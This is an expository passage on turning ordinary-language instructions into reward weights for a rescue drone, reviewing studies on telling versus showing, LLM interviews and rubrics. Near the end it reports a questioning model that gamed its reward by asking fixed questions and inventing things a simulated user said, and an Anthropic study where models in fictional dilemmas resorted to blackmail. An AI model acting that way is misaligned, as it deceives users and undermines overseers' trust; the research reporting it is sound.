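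Familiarity with a subject is a less certain guide to how accurately people state their priorities. Accuracy did not rise with reported experience in any of the studies by Morris and colleagues. People reported their weights more accurately for homes than for films. One possible reason is that size and traffic mean much the same to everyone, while the quality of a film's plot is hard to separate from that of its dialogue. If so, an operator's years in mountain rescue matter less than whether the operator understands a feature the way the software defines it. An operator who prioritises "trails" may be thinking of maintained paths, while the map may include every old logging track.

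People may also be less frank about, or less aware of, some priorities than others. Morris and colleagues point to social choices, where people may not want to know or admit that a bias influenced them. This is less of a problem in a search, but an operator might still hesitate to type that they think the hiker is dead and that the drone should look below the cliffs.

People can most easily state the priorities they chose deliberately. For example, an operator who avoids the north valley because another team is searching it knows the reason before using the tablet.

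## Priorities given in ordinary language

An operator who knows why the north valley is off limits can give the reason in a sentence: "Search the trails first and stay out of the north valley, because another team has it." But the drone needs numbers, and the sentence has none. Language models, programs that learn to predict text from large collections of it, can supply the numbers in three ways.

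### From a sentence to a reward

The most direct way is to give the language model the feature list and ask it to weight each feature. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, did this with ChatGPT for a simulated household robot. For a robot that has to search a house at midnight without waking a child, they suggest weights of 0 for speed, 0.3 for exploration and 0.7 for safety. From the operator's sentence, a model might return 2 for trails, −3 for the north valley and 0 for everything else. It could just as easily return −1 for the valley, and the drone in the first worked example would then fly through it.

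The language model can also write the reward function as a short program:

```
def reward(cell, visited):
    if in_north_valley(cell): return -100
    if cell in visited: return 0
    return 2 * closeness_to_trail(cell)
```

A program can express rules that a weighted sum can't. The second line makes the valley a strict priority, because a 50-cell flight with a discount of 0.95 can earn at most 37 points from trails, too few to offset a penalty of 100. The third line stops the drone from hovering over one trail cell. The operator also gave a reason, so the program could lift the ban once the other team leaves, if the software tracks the teams. Anyone who can read code can check these lines. But the program can use only the software's measurements, so a line about cliffs would fail on a map that doesn't mark them.

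The third way needs no formula, because a model that handles both images and text scores how well a record of what the robot did fits a phrase. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model like this for a robot arm. The model takes camera images from the whole run and a question about the score on a named quality, such as carefulness. It gives a number for each moment, and the sum is the run's reward for that quality.

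For the operator's sentence, such a model would score each flight on "searched the trails first" and "stayed out of the north valley". It might also be able to score "looked closely at the cliffs", since cliffs show up in camera footage even when the map leaves them out. The scores are harder to check than a list of weights, and the drone has to fly or simulate a route before the model can score it.

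### When telling works better than showing

All three methods assume that people teach well in words. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested this with pairs of people playing an online game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a figure around the screen and collect shapes, each worth +1 or −1. Only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

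The eight kinds of shape differed in colour, outline and fill. In the simplest version, one property determined a shape's value. For example, all blue shapes were good. Harder versions combined properties, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". At the end, the learner said what each kind was worth.

In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, learners taught in words gave more correct answers than learners who watched demonstrations, and the gap grew as the rule became more complex. The published regression implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high for learners taught in words with the simplest rule, 2.3 times with the middle one and 3.6 times with the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, even when the correct rule was the middle one.

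The second experiment, with 284 pairs, shows that teaching through language depends on the teacher seeing the objects' features. Sumers and colleagues hid the colours, outlines and fills from some of the teachers, who could still see which objects were good. Teachers using chat then had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", and their learners did much worse. Even with the simplest rule, these pairs scored lower than pairs using demonstrations.

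Hiding the properties hardly affected the demonstrators. In three-quarters of their demonstrations, they played the best possible round, which they could do without words. At the middle level of difficulty, teachers found demonstrating easy, but their learners found the task hard. When the learner is a machine, that difficulty means it needs more data and computation.

Telling therefore works best when both sides share the words for what matters. A rescuer and a drone may share "trail", but none of RINAO's six map features corresponds to "the kind of slope people slide down". Here the learner lacks the property, a case Sumers and colleagues did not test. They also point out that people still teach dance, cooking and sport largely by showing, despite having many specialised words for them.

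Simulated agents show a similar pattern. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones. Language also held up better when the teacher was not very competent, which supports having people describe a task they can't do well instead of demonstrating it.

People using language also leave things out. In an earlier experiment, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers using chat named the most valuable objects, pink circles, straight away, but mentioned that triangles were worthless only later, if at all. A learner told only about pink circles has to guess the value of triangles.

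### How much input a sentence saves

In 2023, Hwang and colleagues made an early measurement of how much data one sentence can replace. Their robot looked for objects in simulated houses and could weight five objectives, including speed, safety and exploration. People conveyed their priorities for five scenarios by demonstrating, comparing routes or writing an instruction. The researchers scored the estimated weights by their similarity to weights set by experts, with 1 meaning identical proportions. They also showed people pairs of routes and asked which suited a given scenario, so a robot with no information about the person's priorities would win half the comparisons.

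| Input | Amount | Similarity to experts' weights | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1 | 0.61 | 60% |
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Comparisons of two routes | 50 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Comparisons of two groups of routes | 25 | 0.94 | 65% |

One instruction beat 50 ordinary comparisons on both measures, but its similarity of 0.61 is modest. Giving all five objectives equal weight, without any input from the person, would score 0.45 if the person cared about only one objective and 0.63 if they cared equally about two. The result also depended on the ChatGPT prompt, with similarities ranging from 0.48 to 0.61. Today's language models are far stronger, so a similar test would probably favour the instruction more.

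The robot could act on new weights immediately only because it had already practised for 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses, with different weights each time. That practice used computation but no human time, so a count of human inputs doesn't include it.

Torne and colleagues use language to get more from each comparison. People usually compare two robot runs by answering which was better overall, which is awkward if one run handled toast with its fingers and the other used the spatula but dropped the toast. In this method, people watch two videos and answer separately for qualities such as speed, hygiene and smoothness. The robot then learns from the scores on each quality. The researchers compared this with asking only for an overall preference, and collected about as many answers for that version as the named qualities had produced, except in the shorts task, where matching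 cost too much:

| Task | Starting demonstrations | Pairs compared on named qualities | Success | Pairs compared overall | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 100 | 325 | 94% | 1,625 | 77% |
| Plate toast | 148 | 295 | 70% | 1,492 | 10% |
| Fold shorts | 138 | 239 | 55% | 1,336 | 30% |
| Put a cube in the right bowl | 0 | 250 | 81% | 800 | 19% |

On average the robot succeeded 75 percent of the time with named qualities and 34 percent with overall preferences. Each figure in the individual rows comes from about 20 attempts, so it is rough, but the gap between the averages is far too large to be chance. Each answer about a named quality also took people a little over half as long as an overall judgment, because one viewing of the videos produced several answers. A pair judged on five qualities took about 2.7 times as long as a pair judged overall, but it gave five answers.

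It is less clear how much of this gain comes from language. In the simulated tasks, the reward model had a separate output for each quality and used no language, and the method still did better than overall preferences. One simulated robot had seen fast demonstrations of placing a nut on the left peg but only slow ones for the right. Separating the qualities let it learn to place the nut on the right peg quickly, in about 253 steps, compared with about 392 for the version trained on overall preferences.

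Ordinary language helps most when nobody has listed the qualities in advance. People comparing runs of the toast task came up with 41 different labels for qualities, and a language model can treat "speed", "fast" and "efficient" as the same one. On the other three real tasks, the researchers chose the qualities beforehand.

An instruction can also resolve ambiguity that demonstrations leave. A thousand flights over the small map could not show whether the operator liked trails or avoided water, but the four-word instruction "Keep off the water" makes that clear. *Masked IRL*, the 2026 method quoted earlier, uses an instruction to decide which details of a demonstration the learner should ignore.

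A language model can filter out some irrelevant features without any instruction, as in the filter Merker and colleagues built with GPT-5.2. In one of their simulations, four of the eight features were distractors, and removing them cuts the number of possible sets of neglected features from 256 to 16.

### Letting the model ask the questions

To write a good instruction, a person has to think of everything that matters without help. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 interview people instead. They compared the interviews with written prompts and, in one of three tasks, with labelled examples. Everyone had up to five minutes, so the methods are comparable in human time, unlike those in most of the robot studies.

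Each of the 388 participants explained which articles they liked to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. They then judged 16 articles, 28 situations or 54 addresses. GPT-4 predicted these judgments from the explanations, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to each person's real answers and how quickly that probability rose over the five minutes spent explaining.

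Interviews with open-ended questions did significantly better than written prompts on the article and email address tasks, and about as well on the bread task. They also did better than labelled examples, which the researchers tried only on articles. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less demanding, especially when they only had to answer yes or no or judge an example.

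By the end of the five minutes, the methods' results were closer together, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The main advantage of an interview is therefore that it reaches a good estimate sooner. This would matter in a search, where an operator might have one minute to spare.

A poor interviewer can waste a participant's time. When the researchers tried the open model Mixtral as the interviewer, one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked more than ten questions about it. The participant asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral then asked about articles on how running builds resilience in emergencies.

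Later work tries to improve the questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) removes answers one at a time from a complete user profile, then trains a model to ask the questions that would restore them. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) gives the interviewer a message limit, lets it stop early when it has enough information, and turns the answers into written rules, which an operator could read and correct.

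In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller model to choose the questions. The model learns which preferences tend to go together from data on many people's complete preferences. For instance, if a user dislikes a conversational tone, the next question is about formal definitions. After five questions, the model predicts the user's remaining preferences, and a language model writes an answer to suit the user.

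Bose and colleagues score the answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Averaged over four subjects, the approaches compare like this:

| How the system learns the user's preferences | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small model of how preferences go together | 5 | 81 |
| Average user's preferences | 0 | 76 |
| Language model trained by trial and error to ask questions | 5 | 69 |
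| Language model told to ask informative questions | 5 | 25 |

The five questions added only about 5 points over using the average user's preferences. Most of the information came from data about other people, which covered 50 users on each of 80 training problems in every subject, or about 4,000 profiles per subject. A frontier model interviewing real people could do much better, since the users were simulated and the language models in the last two rows had only 8 billion parameters. But Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29 percent of frontier models' attempts to ask about preferences led to worse answers than asking nothing.

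### Principles and rubrics for training language models

Companies that train language models also write priorities in ordinary language, on a far larger scale. One form is a rubric, a list of criteria that a model uses to score each answer. The scores can serve as the reward in training. A drone could learn the same way from scores on a criterion such as "stayed out of the north valley".

The trial-and-error model in Bose and colleagues' comparison learned from scores like these and found ways to score well without learning about the user. On mathematics problems, it asked everyone the same questions regardless of their answers. With a simulated user who talked more freely, it made up things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulator accepted them. The reward covered only the final answer, so it did not discourage this.

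A written principle can apply to more than one answer. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, a document that describes the values the company wants Claude to have and explains the reasons for them. The company treats the constitution as the final authority, and all other training has to be consistent with it.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026 by Kutasov and colleagues, compares ways of training values into a model. One test put models in fictional dilemmas where some resorted to blackmail. Training on situations very similar to the test lowered the blackmail rate but did not improve results on a separate automated audit. Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

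Three other kinds of training data carried over better, although they did not resemble the test: documents about the constitution, stories about AIs behaving admirably, and conversations in which Claude advises someone facing an ethical dilemma. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, 3 million tokens (word fragments) of advice conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. In another comparison, training on examples of good behaviour cut the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent, and including the ethical reasoning in the same examples cut it to 3 percent.

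This fits what Sumers and colleagues found with people, since a learner that sees only examples has to work out the rule and may settle on one that is too narrow. The explanations probably work as well as they do because the model has already learned the concepts they refer to, much as the word "blue" works between two people who can both see colours.

Anthropic chose the values and trained the model towards them, so this kind of training does not infer an unknown reward function or estimate what any particular person values. A good audit result shows that the model has adopted the chosen values, but not whether an individual user shares them. A drone running on such a model would still have to find out where its operator wants it to search.

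### What the language model fills in

The operator's sentence is quick to write because the language model's earlier training, called pretraining, included text about trails, valleys and rescue teams. "Trails first" picks one feature out of six, which gives at most 2.6 of the roughly 40 bits needed to pin down all six map weights. Almost everything else in the estimate comes from the model's prior, the expectations it formed in pretraining about what people who write such sentences usually want. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026), a study of how people write prompts, describes the same thing in everyday use, where a model may guess what the user wants if a prompt is vague or lacks key details.

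An experiment in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) gives an idea of how much the guesses can contribute. The method uses a language model to choose among options such as flights and headphones according to a user's written preferences. The researchers also ran it without the preferences, leaving only a description of the user's role and of the options' attributes. Adding the preferences generally improved the choices of a LLaMA model, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the results with and without them mostly overlapped. Gemini may have guessed well from the role, or, as the researchers suggest, it may be too small to use the preferences reliably.

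Predictions from the same interviews can also change with the model that makes them. Li and colleagues gave interviews conducted by GPT-4 to a newer model, GPT-4o, and asked it to predict the participants' answers. The interviews still did best for articles, but for email addresses they fell behind the other methods because GPT-4o took careless answers more literally.

RINAO's weight of 6 for a prioritised feature is also a prior, but anyone can read it, and it stays the same until someone changes it. A language model's prior is spread over billions of parameters, and a count of the operator's inputs leaves out the text the model was trained on.

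The prior helps when an operator's priorities are typical, but it can produce the wrong weights when the operator knows something unusual. For example, an operator might think the hiker left the trail to shelter from the snow and wind among the trees. If they type only "stay out of the north valley", a language model may well also put a high weight on trails, because most searches start there.

Software could catch this by running the language model twice, once with the operator's sentence and once without it. If the trail weight was 2 both times, the sentence did not affect it, and the software could ask the operator about trails before the drone took off.
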